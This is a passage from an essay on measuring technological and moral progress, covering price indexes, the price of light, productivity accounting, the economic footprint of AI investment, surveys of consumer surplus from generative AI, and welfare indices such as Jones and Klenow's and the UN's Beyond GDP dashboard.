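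Gray would point to the millions of people whom the Nazi and Soviet governments forced to work in camps in the twentieth century. Germany had led the world in physics and chemistry only a few years before. The camps show that people can lose moral gains quickly and that scientific knowledge does not protect those gains, but not that the gains are always temporary. No country has restored legal slavery since 1981, and the return of torture after 2001 caused a scandal, which it would not have done in 1600. Scientific skills can disappear too, so science and ethics differ in this respect only by degree.

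Some philosophers doubt that these changes are a growth of knowledge. Everyone judges the past by present values, so any change would tend to look like an improvement to later generations. The slaveholders' inconsistency is a partial answer, because anyone could have noticed it at the time, whatever their values. But consistency doesn't settle which values are right, and someone who doesn't believe in moral truths can explain abolition as a change in what people cared about.

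Even if moral knowledge grows, it may not prevent the harms that Bostrom describes. If a thousand people know how to make a deadly virus and 999 of them know better than to release it, the last one may still release it. Technical knowledge can do great harm when very few people have it, so moral knowledge has to reach nearly everyone to prevent that harm. A vaccine or an effective inspection system can protect people without persuading everyone, which makes protective technology and good institutions more useful here than moral argument.

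### Why a measure needs weights

Suppose scientists discover how to engineer a deadly virus and how to make a vaccine against any such virus, one in 2030 and the other in 2040. If the vaccine comes first, the virus might do little damage, but if the virus comes first, millions of people might die before there is a vaccine. A measure that only adds up discoveries would give the same total in 2040 in either case.

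To tell them apart, the measure would have to weight each discovery according to what else people knew at the time. The virus might have a large negative weight in 2030 if there was no vaccine, and a weight close to zero in 2040 if there was one. Trivial truths, such as how heavy each grain of sand is, show that some knowledge should count for very little, and dangerous discoveries suggest that some should count against progress.

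Someone who accepts the constitutive claim would reject negative weights and might weight discoveries by how much they explain. Nuclear fission would then count far more than the mixture of salt and sugar that saved children from cholera. That ranking is coherent, but it puts explanation ahead of survival. Someone who cares about welfare would probably reverse it, and would still have to decide how to weigh extra consumption against a risk to life. In Jones's example, that decision alone determines whether AI-driven growth should continue for four and a half years or forty.

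Market prices can't supply these weights. Buyers pay a company for the usefulness of a dangerous technique, but the company bears very little of the risk to everybody else, so the price mostly leaves out the danger.

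## Measuring technological change through prices, productivity and investment

Market prices leave out much of the danger in a new technology and can hide how much better it is than the old one. For example, the prices of a candle and a light bulb don't show how much the light from each costs. Economists have tried to improve the official figures for prices, productivity and investment so that they reflect technological change.

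### The price of light

In the mid-1990s the economist William Nordhaus wanted to know the cost of light itself, whatever people burned to get it. Tim Harford describes Nordhaus's experiments in the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*. Nordhaus burned nine kilograms of wood, which lasted three hours, and recorded the light with a photographer's meter. He then lit a Roman oil lamp, and an eggcup of sesame oil burned all day, more brightly than the wood. He measured light in lumen-hours. A candle gives off about 13 lumens, so it produces about 13 lumen-hours in an hour.

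Price indexes followed the prices of the things people bought to make light, rather than the price of light itself. Suppose a dollar buys candles that give 100 lumen-hours, and then lamp oil comes on the market that gives 1,000 lumen-hours for a dollar. A household that switches to oil pays a tenth as much for the same amount of light. But if the prices of candles and oil stay constant, an index that follows both doesn't change.

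Bresnahan and Gordon (1996), in *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*, report Nordhaus's finding that light in 1992 cost about a three-hundredth of what it had cost in 1800, even without adjusting for inflation. Nordhaus estimates in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality* that conventional price indexes overstated the price of light by a factor of between 900 and 1,600 over that period. A conventional index would therefore show light becoming three to five times as expensive. The error was only about 3.6 per cent a year, but it compounds to a factor of nearly 900 over 192 years.

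Nordhaus then guessed how large such errors might be for other goods, from food, which had changed little, to transport and medical care, which had changed enormously. Official figures show real wages rising 13-fold between 1800 and 1992, but Nordhaus put the true rise at between 40-fold and 190-fold. The economist Charles Hulten tested these figures by working backwards from the average American's disposable income in 1991, about $17,200. In 1991 prices, the official figure implies an income of $1,300 in 1800, and Nordhaus's estimates imply $430 and $90. An income of $90 a year is 25 cents a day, which would hardly have bought enough flour to live on, so the 190-fold estimate can't be right.

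Bresnahan and Gordon suggest that extra light has diminishing returns. The first lamp in a dark house is worth far more than the fiftieth, so a household with 300 times as much light is not 300 times better off. The result for lighting is much more secure than the guesses about other goods, but light is an unusually easy case, because people have wanted much the same thing from a campfire and a bulb, and a meter can measure it.

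### Better products and new ones

Statisticians use hedonic pricing to compare a new model of a product with an old one. They estimate how much buyers pay for each feature from the prices of many models on sale at the same time. Suppose they find that a laptop costs $200 plus $20 for every gigabyte of memory, so a model with 8 gigabytes costs $360. A year later its replacement has 16 gigabytes and costs $400, so the listed price has risen by 11 per cent. But a 16-gigabyte laptop would have cost $520 the year before, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 23 per cent.

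For computing equipment the adjustment can be huge. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, compare two graphics processors, the kind of chip that AI developers use to train models. One sold for $349 in 2007 and could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second. The other sold for $299 in 2024 and could do 15.1 trillion. The price of each trillion calculations a second therefore fell from $1,163 to about $20, or by roughly 21 per cent a year. (They give 24 per cent, which is the rate measured in logarithms.)

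Hedonic pricing works only for features that someone can measure. Bresnahan and Gordon point out that a car's weight helps predict its price, although drivers don't want weight for its own sake, and that handling, which drivers do care about, is hard to measure. A faster computer may also use up its extra speed running more complicated software that does little more for its owner.

Products with no predecessor are even harder to deal with. No earlier drug killed bacteria as penicillin did, so there was no older price to adjust. American statisticians often waited to add new products to the consumer price index, and did not add cars until 1935. Daniel Raff and Manuel Trajtenberg later estimated that the quality-adjusted price of cars had fallen by about 5 per cent a year since 1906, relative to other consumer prices. At that rate, the index missed a fall of about three-quarters.

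Jerry Hausman's solution is to treat a new product as if it had always been on sale at a price just high enough that nobody bought it. For Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, a breakfast cereal, he estimated that price at about twice what shops charged. He calculated that by ignoring such products, official statisticians might be overstating cereal prices by as much as 25 per cent. This seems a lot for new flavours, since people eat each new cereal in place of another and some novelties soon wear off. Bresnahan and Gordon give the example of hemlines. If people pay extra for short skirts one year and long ones a few years later, a statistician who counted each switch as a gain would record progress every time the fashion changed.

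There may also be no single correct figure for the rise in the cost of living. Bresnahan and Gordon ask whether a person with $1,000 would rather spend it from the 1893 catalogue of Sears, an American mail-order company, or from the 1993 one. By the official index, prices had risen more than tenfold. They suspect that most people would say the cost of living rose three, five or seven times, but would like to buy steak at the 1893 price of 50 cents a pound and a video recorder from 1993. How much the cost of living has risen depends on whether a person wants the steak or the video recorder more.

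The problem becomes extreme over several centuries. Significance, a statistics magazine, notes that by Angus Maddison's estimates, Haiti in 2008 had the same real GDP per person as Germany in 1500. Yet about two-thirds of Haitians had mobile phones, and a newborn Haitian could expect to live to 63, compared with 40 in sixteenth-century Europe.

### What labour and capital do not explain

Total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth not explained by growth in labour and capital, is simple to calculate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives the growth rates for American private business outside farming in 2025. The Bureau weights labour and capital by their shares of total costs. Weights of 62 per cent for labour and 38 per cent for capital reproduce its total.

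| | Growth in 2025 | Weight | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 1.1% | 0.62 | 0.7 |
| Capital | 2.7% | 0.38 | 1.0 |
| Labour and capital combined | 1.7% | | 1.7 |
| Output | 2.6% | | |
| Total factor productivity | | | 0.9 |

The Bureau's own figure is 0.8, because it works with unrounded numbers. Its measure of labour accounts for education and age as well as hours, so the remainder doesn't include gains from a better-educated workforce.

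In an early calculation of this kind, *Resource and Output Trends in the United States Since 1870* (1956), Moses Abramovitz found that more labour and capital per person explained little of the growth in American output per person since the 1870s. He called the rest "some sort of measure of our ignorance", meaning that it contains everything the calculation leaves out. He later wrote in *Search for the Sources of Growth* that this remainder had clearly never measured the advance of applied knowledge alone, and that it even understated economists' ignorance. For example, firms often buy machines because somebody has invented better ones, so some of the growth attributed to capital would not have happened without the invention.

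The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists technological change, efficiency, economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms as sources of growth in total factor productivity. Errors in price indexes also affect the measure. If statisticians overstate output price inflation by one percentage point, they understate total factor productivity growth by one point.

Yearly figures are therefore a poor measure of growth in knowledge. Total factor productivity grew by 1.5 per cent in 2024 and 0.8 per cent in 2025, but this does not mean that Americans learned about half as much in the second year. Averages over longer periods are more informative. Growth slowed from 1.3 per cent a year between 2000 and 2007 to 0.6 per cent between 2007 and 2019, then recovered to 1.0 per cent between 2019 and 2025.

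Total factor productivity would not track all new knowledge even if the Bureau measured everything perfectly, because the Bureau counts software and research as capital. A firm's return on a discovery it paid for therefore counts as a return on capital, and only the benefits that others get without paying remain in total factor productivity. In 2024, research accounted for 0.7 points of the 2.7 per cent growth in capital, and so for roughly 0.3 points of growth in output.

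### Time prices

In *Superabundance* (2022), Marian Tupy and Gale Pooley avoid general price indexes by using time prices. A good's time price is its money price divided by hourly pay, which gives the time someone has to work to buy it. A person who earns $20 an hour has to work 18 minutes to buy a $6 sandwich.

Light is a good example, using Nordhaus's figures. Harford writes that 60 hours of gathering wood once provided 1,000 lumen-hours, which a modern bulb produces in 54 minutes. By the early 1990s, 60 hours' pay bought 52 years of light from such a bulb, or about 506,000 periods of 54 minutes. The time price of 1,000 lumen-hours was therefore 0.43 seconds of work (60 hours, or 216,000 seconds, divided by 506,000). In 1800 it was still about five hours, according to Human Progress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now*.

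Tupy and Pooley calculated that the average time price of 50 basic commodities, such as beef, cocoa and aluminium, fell by about 75 per cent between 1980 and 2020. The writer George Gilder, who wrote the foreword to their book, draws the stronger conclusion that wealth is knowledge, growth is learning, and time prices measure how much people have learned. He cites learning curves as evidence. In 1936, for instance, the engineer Theodore Wright found that the cost of an aeroplane fell by about 20 per cent each time the total number built doubled.

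Gilder makes a version of the measurement claim, but his indicator, the time price, depends on wages. The time price of light fell by a factor of about 40,000 between 1800 and 1992. Real wages rose 13-fold on the official index, so light became about 3,000 times cheaper relative to everything else people bought. Only this 3,000-fold fall reflects improvements in lighting. The rest reflects higher pay. New ideas did a great deal to raise pay, but so did schooling and extra machines. An oil discovery can also lower time prices by raising wages.

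Time prices also depend on workers' share of output. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), American output per hour rose 2.4 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but hourly pay rose only 0.7 per cent more than consumer prices. The time price of what consumers buy therefore fell only about 0.7 per cent on average. Workers' share of output was 52.7 per cent, the lowest since records began in 1947. If workers had received a larger share, time prices would have fallen faster with the same technology.

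Housing, care and education are harder cases for Gilder. A typical home in England cost about three and a half times a full-time worker's annual pay in 1997 and about eight times in 2023. Builders still knew how to build, but land in popular places is scarce, and planning rules limit what people can put on it.

Growth in knowledge hardly changes the time price of care. If one carer looks after four children and earns the same hourly wage as their parents, an hour of care costs each family 15 minutes of work, before rent and other costs. It will still cost 15 minutes if everyone's wages double. The time price can fall only if carers take on more children or earn less than the parents, and neither is an obvious sign of progress.

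American college tuition nearly tripled between 1998 and 2018 while average hourly pay rose by about 80 per cent, so the time price of college rose by more than half. Perhaps colleges improved, but there is no measure of teaching comparable to the lumen-hour for light. Adjusting for quality can turn an apparent price rise into a fall. In 1998 David Cutler and colleagues found that the real price of heart attack treatment had fallen by about 1 per cent a year once they allowed for the extra months patients lived, even though medical price indexes were rising.

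Tupy and Pooley blame regulation and subsidies for most of the rising time prices. They note that cosmetic surgery, which patients usually pay for out of pocket, now takes less working time to buy. They may well be right about housing, but if planning rules can double the time price of a house, time prices reflect planning rules as well as knowledge.

The choice of goods matters just as much. Suppose a household works one hour a week to pay for light and ten to pay its rent. Later, light takes a hundredth of an hour and rent takes twenty hours. Light has fallen by 99 per cent and rent has risen by 100 per cent, so the simple average shows a rise of half a per cent. The geometric mean, which treats halving and doubling as equal and opposite, shows a fall of 86 per cent. Yet the household's total working time for both has risen from 11 hours to about 20. An average over 50 raw commodities has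 the same weakness, because people in rich countries spend far more on rent and services than on cocoa and aluminium. Time prices are very useful for following one well-defined good over a long period, but an average of them is a poor measure of knowledge.

### Spending on knowledge as investment

Hulten, who had questioned Nordhaus's wage estimates, later worked with Carol Corrado and Daniel Sichel on intangible capital, meaning lasting productive assets without physical form, such as software, designs and methods of organisation. Suppose a firm sells $100 million of shoes and pays a designer $10 million for next year's range. GDP is $100 million if statisticians treat the design like leather, used up in making this year's shoes, and $110 million if they treat it as an investment.

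Corrado, Hulten and Sichel argued that any spending meant to raise future output should count as investment, including spending on training, brands and reorganisation. In a 2009 paper, they estimated that official American figures for 2003 still left out as much as $800 billion of this investment. When they included it, output per worker grew faster, capital became clearly the largest source of that growth, and total factor productivity became correspondingly less important. American statisticians have counted software as investment since 1999 and research since 2013, but still leave out most of the rest.

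Figures for research investment measure effort better than results. Firms rarely sell their own research, so statisticians usually value it at what it cost. If two laboratories each spend $50 million, and one finds a cure while the other finds nothing, each adds $50 million to investment that year. The cure may show up later, in sales or in total factor productivity.

The 2025 System of National Accounts, the latest edition of the international rules, extends this approach to data. The previous edition counted the cost of putting data into a database as investment, but not the cost of producing the data. The new one treats data that a firm uses for more than a year as a produced asset, which statisticians will normally value at the cost of recording, organising and storing them. Most countries will not make the change until around 2030. A supermarket that spends $2 million recording what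 its customers buy will then add $2 million to GDP, even if nobody learns anything from the records. This makes sense in accounts of production, because people did the work and the supermarket expected to benefit, but it means that the measured stock of data can grow without any growth in knowledge.

### The productivity J-curve

Because the accounts omit much intangible investment, a useful technology can make productivity look worse at first. For example, a firm might have 100 workers who each make one unit a year. In the second year, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the firm's work around AI. In the third, all 100 make goods again and produce 1.2 units each.

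| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods produced | 100 | 90 | 120 |
| Redesign, valued at cost | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Measured output per worker | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Output per worker, including the redesign | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

If the redesign is not counted as output, measured productivity falls by 10 per cent and then rises by 33 per cent. If it is counted, productivity stays level and then rises by 20 per cent. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this dip and recovery in measured productivity the productivity J-curve. In 2021 they estimated that, after counting intangible investment related to computers and software, American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than official figures showed. They inferred much of that investment from firms' stock market values, so their estimate would be too high if investors were too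 optimistic.

Believers in the technology can also use the theory to excuse almost any result. When productivity is weak, they can say that firms are still investing, and when it is strong, that the investment is paying off. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, Brynjolfsson argued in early 2026 that the United States was entering this "harvest phase". He cited GDP growth of 3.7 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 and productivity growth of about 2.7 per cent over the year. Later official figures were lower. A chart by Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows GDP growth of only 0.2 per cent in that quarter, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' March estimate of growth in output per hour in private business was 2.2 per cent. The 2.2 per cent is still well above the 1.4 per cent that Brynjolfsson gave as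 the average for the previous decade, so the figures still support his argument, but much less strongly than he thought.

### The AI boom in the accounts

Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.1 per cent over the three months, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The first estimate had been 3.4 per cent, and Brown attributes the revision to stronger consumer spending, software and the AI build-out. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports from the first estimate that investment in computers was growing at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent. Growth may already be slowing, as a forecast given by Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, puts it at 2.9 per cent in the fourth quarter.

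Suppose a company builds a data centre for $10 billion, of which $6 billion pays for imported chips and servers. Investment rises by $10 billion. Statisticians subtract the imports because they were produced abroad, so American GDP rises by $4 billion during construction, the value of the building work and other domestic production. That $4 billion would be the same whether the machines were later used to find another counterexample like the one to the Jacobian conjecture, used to write spam, or left idle.

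GDP correctly includes the $4 billion, because electricians and builders produced something. But it doesn't measure whether anyone has learned anything, or account for how fast chips go out of date. Net domestic product, which subtracts wear and obsolescence much as Kuznets's national income did, would be a better guide to what remains after a few years.

Adding up AI spending can also exaggerate its contribution to growth. Rainey reports that imports of chips and similar goods reduced growth, and that investment in data centres displaced home building, which shrank at a rate of 3.3 per cent. Without the data centres, some of the same builders would have built houses.

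Output per hour is a better place to look for the benefits of using AI. It rose by 2.4 per cent in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' revision of 8 December 2026, up from a first estimate of 2.1 per cent. In the third quarter alone, it grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent, the fastest since 2020. The yearly figure is slightly above the average of 2.2 per cent since 1947 and well above the 1.5 per cent a year of 2007 to 2019. However, the Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* warns that productivity estimates will be biased if the official benchmarks miss unauthorised immigrants who are still working. If their output is counted but their hours aren't, output per hour will look too high.

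Output per hour can also rise just because workers have more equipment. Total factor productivity allows for this by counting new data centres as capital, so building them raises it only if output grows by more than the extra capital can account for. That makes it the most useful official measure for judging what AI has added. But the Bureau did not publish its 2025 figure until March 2026, so the 2026 figure will not be available until 2027, and even then the J-curve could make it too low.

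Nobody has yet measured the price of what AI provides as Nordhaus did for light, partly because there is no good unit. Companies often charge for AI by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. But one answer from a good model may solve a problem that a thousand answers from an older model would not, so an index of token prices would repeat the mistake of tracking the price of candles instead of the price of light. Test scores are not a substitute, because developers can raise them by spending more on computing, whereas productivity rises only when people can accomplish more at the same cost, as Baily and colleagues put it.

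## Measuring benefits instead of output

Nobody has found a good unit for pricing what AI provides, but economists can ask people how much they would miss it. Other researchers measure lifespan, income inequality or life satisfaction instead of goods. All of these approaches measure progress by welfare rather than by knowledge or output.

### Adding what people don't pay for

Suppose a family used to buy encyclopaedias and now reads Wikipedia for free. GDP no longer includes the price of the encyclopaedias, although the family can look up far more than before. GDP leaves out consumer surplus, the value people get from a good beyond what they pay for it. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025), in which the B stands for benefits, proposes a measure that adds the surplus from new and free goods.

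For a new good, Brynjolfsson (2025) starts from the price at which nobody would buy it, as Hausman did for breakfast cereal. For a free good, researchers usually ask how much money people would accept to go without it for a month. If someone pays for the good, their answer already accounts for the money they would save. A person who pays $20 a month for a service worth $50 to them should accept $30 to give it up, which is their surplus.

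In a 2023 version of the work, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting Facebook would add 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to welfare growth, and that counting improvements in smartphones would add about 0.63. The smartphone figure is large, since American GDP per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year.

These values can't simply be added up. Someone might accept $5 to give up either ChatGPT or Gemini, because they could still use the other, but want $100 to give up both. A survey about AI therefore has to ask about all the tools at once.

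### What chatbots are worth to Americans

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, did this in July 2025 and March 2026. They asked American adults who used generative AI whether they would give up all such tools for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for money. Each person received one offer, chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. After discarding unreliable responses, the researchers had 1,491 answers from the first survey and 1,908 from the second.

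One yes or no says little about what a tool is worth to that person, but many answers together show how the share of refusals falls as the offer rises. Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted a curve to them, which can be written as

share who refuse an offer of *p* dollars = 1 / (1 + (*p*/*m*)^*b*)

Here *m* is the median value, the offer that half of users would refuse, and *b* sets how steeply refusals fall as the offer rises. The median in March 2026 was $11.48, and the published results imply that *b* was about 0.41. On this curve, 73 per cent of users would refuse $1, 51 per cent $10, 29 per cent $100 and 18 per cent $500.

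The average value is the area under the curve. A user who would accept $50 but nothing less adds to the share of refusals at every offer up to $50, and so adds $50 to the area. The researchers stopped at $500, their highest offer, and got an average of $124.50 a month. They then multiplied by the number of users aged 18 to 64 and by twelve months:

$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 = about $172 billion a year

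The same calculation for July 2025 was $98 × 98.78 million × 12, or about $116 billion. Of the $56 billion increase, $31 billion came from existing users valuing the tools more and about $20 billion from new users at the old valuation. The remaining $5 billion came from new users valuing the tools above the old valuation.

The surplus has since grown more slowly. In *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen estimates it at $183 billion for July 2026, 58 per cent more than a year earlier. Between March and July the number of users rose, but the average user valued the tools slightly less.

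### How far to trust the total

The total depends heavily on the few people who would refuse large sums to give up the tools. About $86 of the $124.50 mean comes from the part of the curve above $100. If every user valued the tools at the median of $11.48, the yearly surplus would be only $16 billion. The mean is the right average for a national total, but the median better describes a typical user. The median had risen from about $3 in July 2025 (the paper gives both $3.39 and $2.27).

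The total also depends on where the researchers stop counting. The table applies the same curve with other limits.

| Highest value counted | Average per user per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | about $65 | about $90 billion |
| $500 (the limit used) | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | about $200 | about $280 billion |

Under this curve, the total grows without limit as the cap rises, because refusals fall so slowly as the offers increase. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their cap conservative, since 12 per cent of respondents refused even $500. But the curve predicts that about 18 per cent would refuse $500, so the curve probably overstates how many people place a very high value on the tools. That error raises the total while the cap lowers it, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

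Nobody in the survey lost access or received any money, and people may choose differently when they have to live with the result. People also tend to demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, about seven times as much on average in a 2002 review by John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the amount people demand is the right measure for something they already have, and that any bias is likely to be similar in both surveys. The estimated growth in the surplus is therefore more reliable than its estimated size.

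Nearly half of the respondents use AI for work. If a chatbot helps a salesman earn more, he may refuse $100 to give it up for that reason, but his extra sales are already in GDP. Adding the whole $172 billion to GDP would count some of the benefit twice.

People may also place a high value on a product without being glad it exists. In 2023, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks if other students stayed on it, but would have paid $28 for everyone to leave, themselves included. Students who compete with classmates who use chatbots may be in a similar position. A person who has forgotten how to write a report without AI would also demand more to give it up than someone who still can. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) warns that an AI system may become very good at satisfying wants "it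 helps to induce, intensify, or narrow". In that case, a rising surplus might partly reflect growing dependence.

Given these objections, $172 billion is a rough estimate of the benefit of using chatbots, though the benefit is probably still much larger than what consumers pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the estimate with worldwide consumer revenue of $14.2 billion in 2025, a figure forecast in the middle of that year. The gap is consistent with Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only a small share of the gains.

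The surplus is a much poorer guide to the knowledge AI adds. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they leave out changes in the rate of scientific discovery. If a biologist uses a chatbot in 2026 to find a drug that reaches patients in 2040, the survey can include the chatbot's value to the biologist but not the drug's value to the patients. The most common use, reported by 83 per cent of respondents, was looking for information, so much of the surplus probably comes from spreading existing knowledge.

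### Putting a value on a longer life

GDP-B is based on surveys about particular goods, which would not show that a country's people die young. In *Beyond GDP?* (2010), Charles Jones and Peter Klenow combine consumption, leisure, mortality and inequality into one measure of how well people live overall.

They imagine somebody who will live as a random person in some country, without knowing whether they will be rich or poor or how long they will live. They then ask what fraction of American consumption would make a random life in the United States equally attractive. That fraction, λ, is the country's welfare. In a simplified version,

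ln λ = (*e* − *e*\*)/*e*\* × (*u* + ln *c* + *v* − *s*²/2) + ln *c* + (*v* − *v*\*) − (*s*² − *s*\*²)/2

Here *e* is life expectancy, *c* is average consumption as a share of the American average, *v* is the value of leisure and *s* measures how unequal consumption is. Stars mark the American figures. The constant *u*, which is about 5, sets the value of being alive. The researchers choose it to match how much Americans pay to reduce their risk of death.

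Inequality lowers welfare because an extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. On this assumption, someone with an even chance of consuming half the average or one and a half times the average is as well off as someone certain to consume 87 per cent of the average.

Take a country where people consume 70 per cent as much as Americans, have the same leisure and live to 82 instead of 78. Consumption is also more equal there, with *s* at 0.4 instead of 0.6.

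| Component | Contribution to ln λ |
|---|---|
| Lower consumption | −0.357 |
| Longer life | +0.234 |
| Less inequality | +0.100 |
| Total | −0.023 |

Since e^(−0.023) is 0.98, welfare in this country is 98 per cent of the American level. The result depends on how much a year of life is worth. If *u* were 3 instead of 5, welfare would be 88 per cent.

Jones and Klenow found that welfare is highly correlated with GDP per person, which supports Reddy's defence of GDP, but that the two often differ by a lot. Western Europe is much closer to the United States in welfare than in income, and many developing countries are further behind than their incomes suggest. Differences in mortality are the main reason the two measures differ. Longer lives have also added substantially to welfare growth over time.

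The index therefore captures some of the knowledge that GDP misses. Suppose consumption per person in a village is a fiftieth of the US level, and oral rehydration therapy raises life expectancy there by 3 per cent but lowers consumption per person by 1 per cent. Ignoring leisure and inequality, a year of life is worth 5 + ln 0.02, or about 1.1. Longer lives then add about 3.3 per cent to welfare and lower consumption subtracts 1 per cent, so welfare rises by about 2.3 per cent, whereas GDP per person would show only the fall in consumption.

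Disturbingly, the same formula places no value on an extra year of life for people so poor that they consume about 1/150 of the American level, because ln *c* is then −5. Anyone who believes that a poor child's life matters as much as a rich child's will want different weights.

Jones and Klenow (2016) also explain in *Appendix for “Beyond GDP?”* that the index uses data from a single year. Like life expectancy, it assumes that today's death rates at each age will continue, and it gives every country the same future growth in consumption. So the index would not have risen immediately after Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria.

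### The Human Development Index

The Human Development Index is simpler. The UN Development Programme scores life expectancy, schooling and the logarithm of income per person from 0 to 1 and takes the geometric mean of the three scores. A country that scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, for example, gets the cube root of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.73.

Giving the three parts equal weight is transparent, but the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP calls it "essentially arbitrary". The economist Martin Ravallion pointed out that it hides trade-offs between life expectancy and income. In a country with a life expectancy of 60 and an income of $1,000 per person, an extra year of life raises the index as much as an extra $59 of income. In a country with a life expectancy of 72 and an income of $10,000 per person, the equivalent is about $930. So the index has the same problem with poor countries as Jones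 and Klenow's measure, but without their explicit assumption about the value of life. Its education score measures years of schooling and doesn't count discoveries.

### The UN's dashboard

The UN expert group tried to avoid hidden weights by listing indicators separately. Its May 2026 report, *Counting What Counts*, lists 31. Five concern peace, human rights and the planet, such as deaths in conflicts and greenhouse gas emissions. Fourteen cover current well-being, including household income, healthy life expectancy, loneliness and clean water. Six cover equity, and six cover the resources that will support future well-being.

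Education, research and technology have only a small place in the list:

- The education indicators are the share of children and young people with basic reading and mathematics, and the share of youth and adults with computing skills.
- The share of young people who are not in education, work or training is an indicator of human capital.
- The index of overlapping deprivations counts missed schooling as one kind of poverty.
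- The stock of produced capital includes research and software under the international accounting rules, mostly valued at cost.

None of these indicators shows whether anyone has discovered anything. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP deliberately leaves out research, innovation and the other "enablers" of progress to make the dashboard easier to interpret. It does suggest developing indicators of how countries affect each other, including through technology such as open-source software. A country that gives away a useful discovery might get credit under those indicators.

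The group is more direct about AI, saying it would be "myopic" to judge AI by its contribution to GDP alone, because AI might speed up productivity but also cause mass unemployment or lead to new weapons. The group's only indicator specific to digital technology measures computing skills, and it admits that this does not fully capture who gains and who is at risk.

The dashboard has gaps in its data. Only 18 per cent of countries have figures for satisfaction with public services, and the biodiversity figures end in 2014. Like any dashboard, it also does not combine its indicators into one overall measure. The members discussed adding a headline number, such as household income adjusted for inequality and health, but could not agree on one.

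Governments also disagree about how many headline numbers to use. According to the United Nations (2026), some want none, some want a few and others want a single index. Talks began in May and resumed in November under Spain and Malaysia, which have published a plan that leads to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. By then, more than 160 governments, organisations and other contributors had commented, and Mexico had matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own statistics. The United Nations University says the process "may take years, rather than months".

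### Europe and the United States

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has gone further and combined its indicators. In its comparison, a well-being index rose much faster in Europe than in the United States, although European GDP per person grew more slowly. *A comparison of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing across the Atlantic* (Benczur, Cariboni and colleagues, 2026) also reports a broader index, which rose by 4.0 points in the European Union between 2010 and 2023 and fell by 0.5 in the United States.

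The broader index uses 42 indicators. As the Joint Research Centre explains, each runs from 0, the worst value any country in the comparison had in those years, to 1, the best. The researchers average the indicators within each of six components, such as current well-being, nature and inequality, and then take the geometric mean of the six averages.

With this method, the results depend on which countries are compared. Suppose life expectancy ranges from 60 to 85. An extra year then adds 4 points to a country's score for that indicator. If the researchers drop the country at 60 and the next lowest is at 75, the same extra year adds 10 points. So a gain of 9.5 points is meaningful only relative to the countries compared, and doesn't mean that Europeans live 9.5 per cent better.

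In 2022, average income was nearly 30 per cent higher in the United States than in the European Union, but life expectancy was 78.0 years, compared with 80.5 in the EU. In 2023, road accidents killed 12.2 Americans per 100,000 and 4.4 Europeans. On a scale from 0 to 10, Americans rated their lives 0.84 points higher than Europeans did in 2010, but only about 0.15 higher in 2023. When the researchers adjusted income for life expectancy and inequality, much as Jones and Klenow do, they found that the EU had overtaken the United States by 2022.

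But the United States scores far higher than Europe on one component, "resources for the future", and its lead barely shrank, from 12.6 points to 11.4. Americans have about 30 per cent more produced assets per person, and the share of people with a degree is about 10 percentage points higher. Brosio and Giovannini use the comparison to argue that Europe is doing better than people think, but they accept that Europe needs more investment.

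We can learn almost nothing from the comparison about which side adds more to knowledge. The difference in road deaths, for example, mostly reflects how people use what road engineers everywhere already know. Europeans also benefit from chatbots that American companies developed, just as Americans benefit from European drugs. Separate national scores count a benefit in the country where people enjoy it, no matter who made the discovery.

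### Discoveries that pay off decades later

Oral rehydration therapy shows how long the delay between a discovery and its benefits can be. The biochemist Robert Crane proposed the mechanism behind it in 1960, but the large fall in children's deaths from diarrhoea came in the 1980s. A good index of well-being would have recorded that fall, which is what mattered to the children and their parents, but it would not have shown in 1960 that anything important had happened.

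An index of knowledge could have counted the discovery immediately, but only as one more finding in biochemistry, because nobody yet knew how many lives it would save. The index also would not have shown whether the salts were reaching children twenty years later.

Measures of welfare and knowledge can even move in opposite directions. In 2020, American life expectancy fell by nearly two years, mostly because of Covid-19, while scientists developed vaccines against it faster than anyone had developed a vaccine before. The deaths showed how Americans were living that year, but anyone who wanted to know how they might live in 2022 also needed to know about the vaccines.

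Welfare measures are also slow to reflect dangers. If a laboratory discovers a cheap way to make a deadly virus, life expectancy and life satisfaction stay the same until somebody uses it. An index of knowledge could reflect the danger earlier, but only if it gave dangerous discoveries negative weights.

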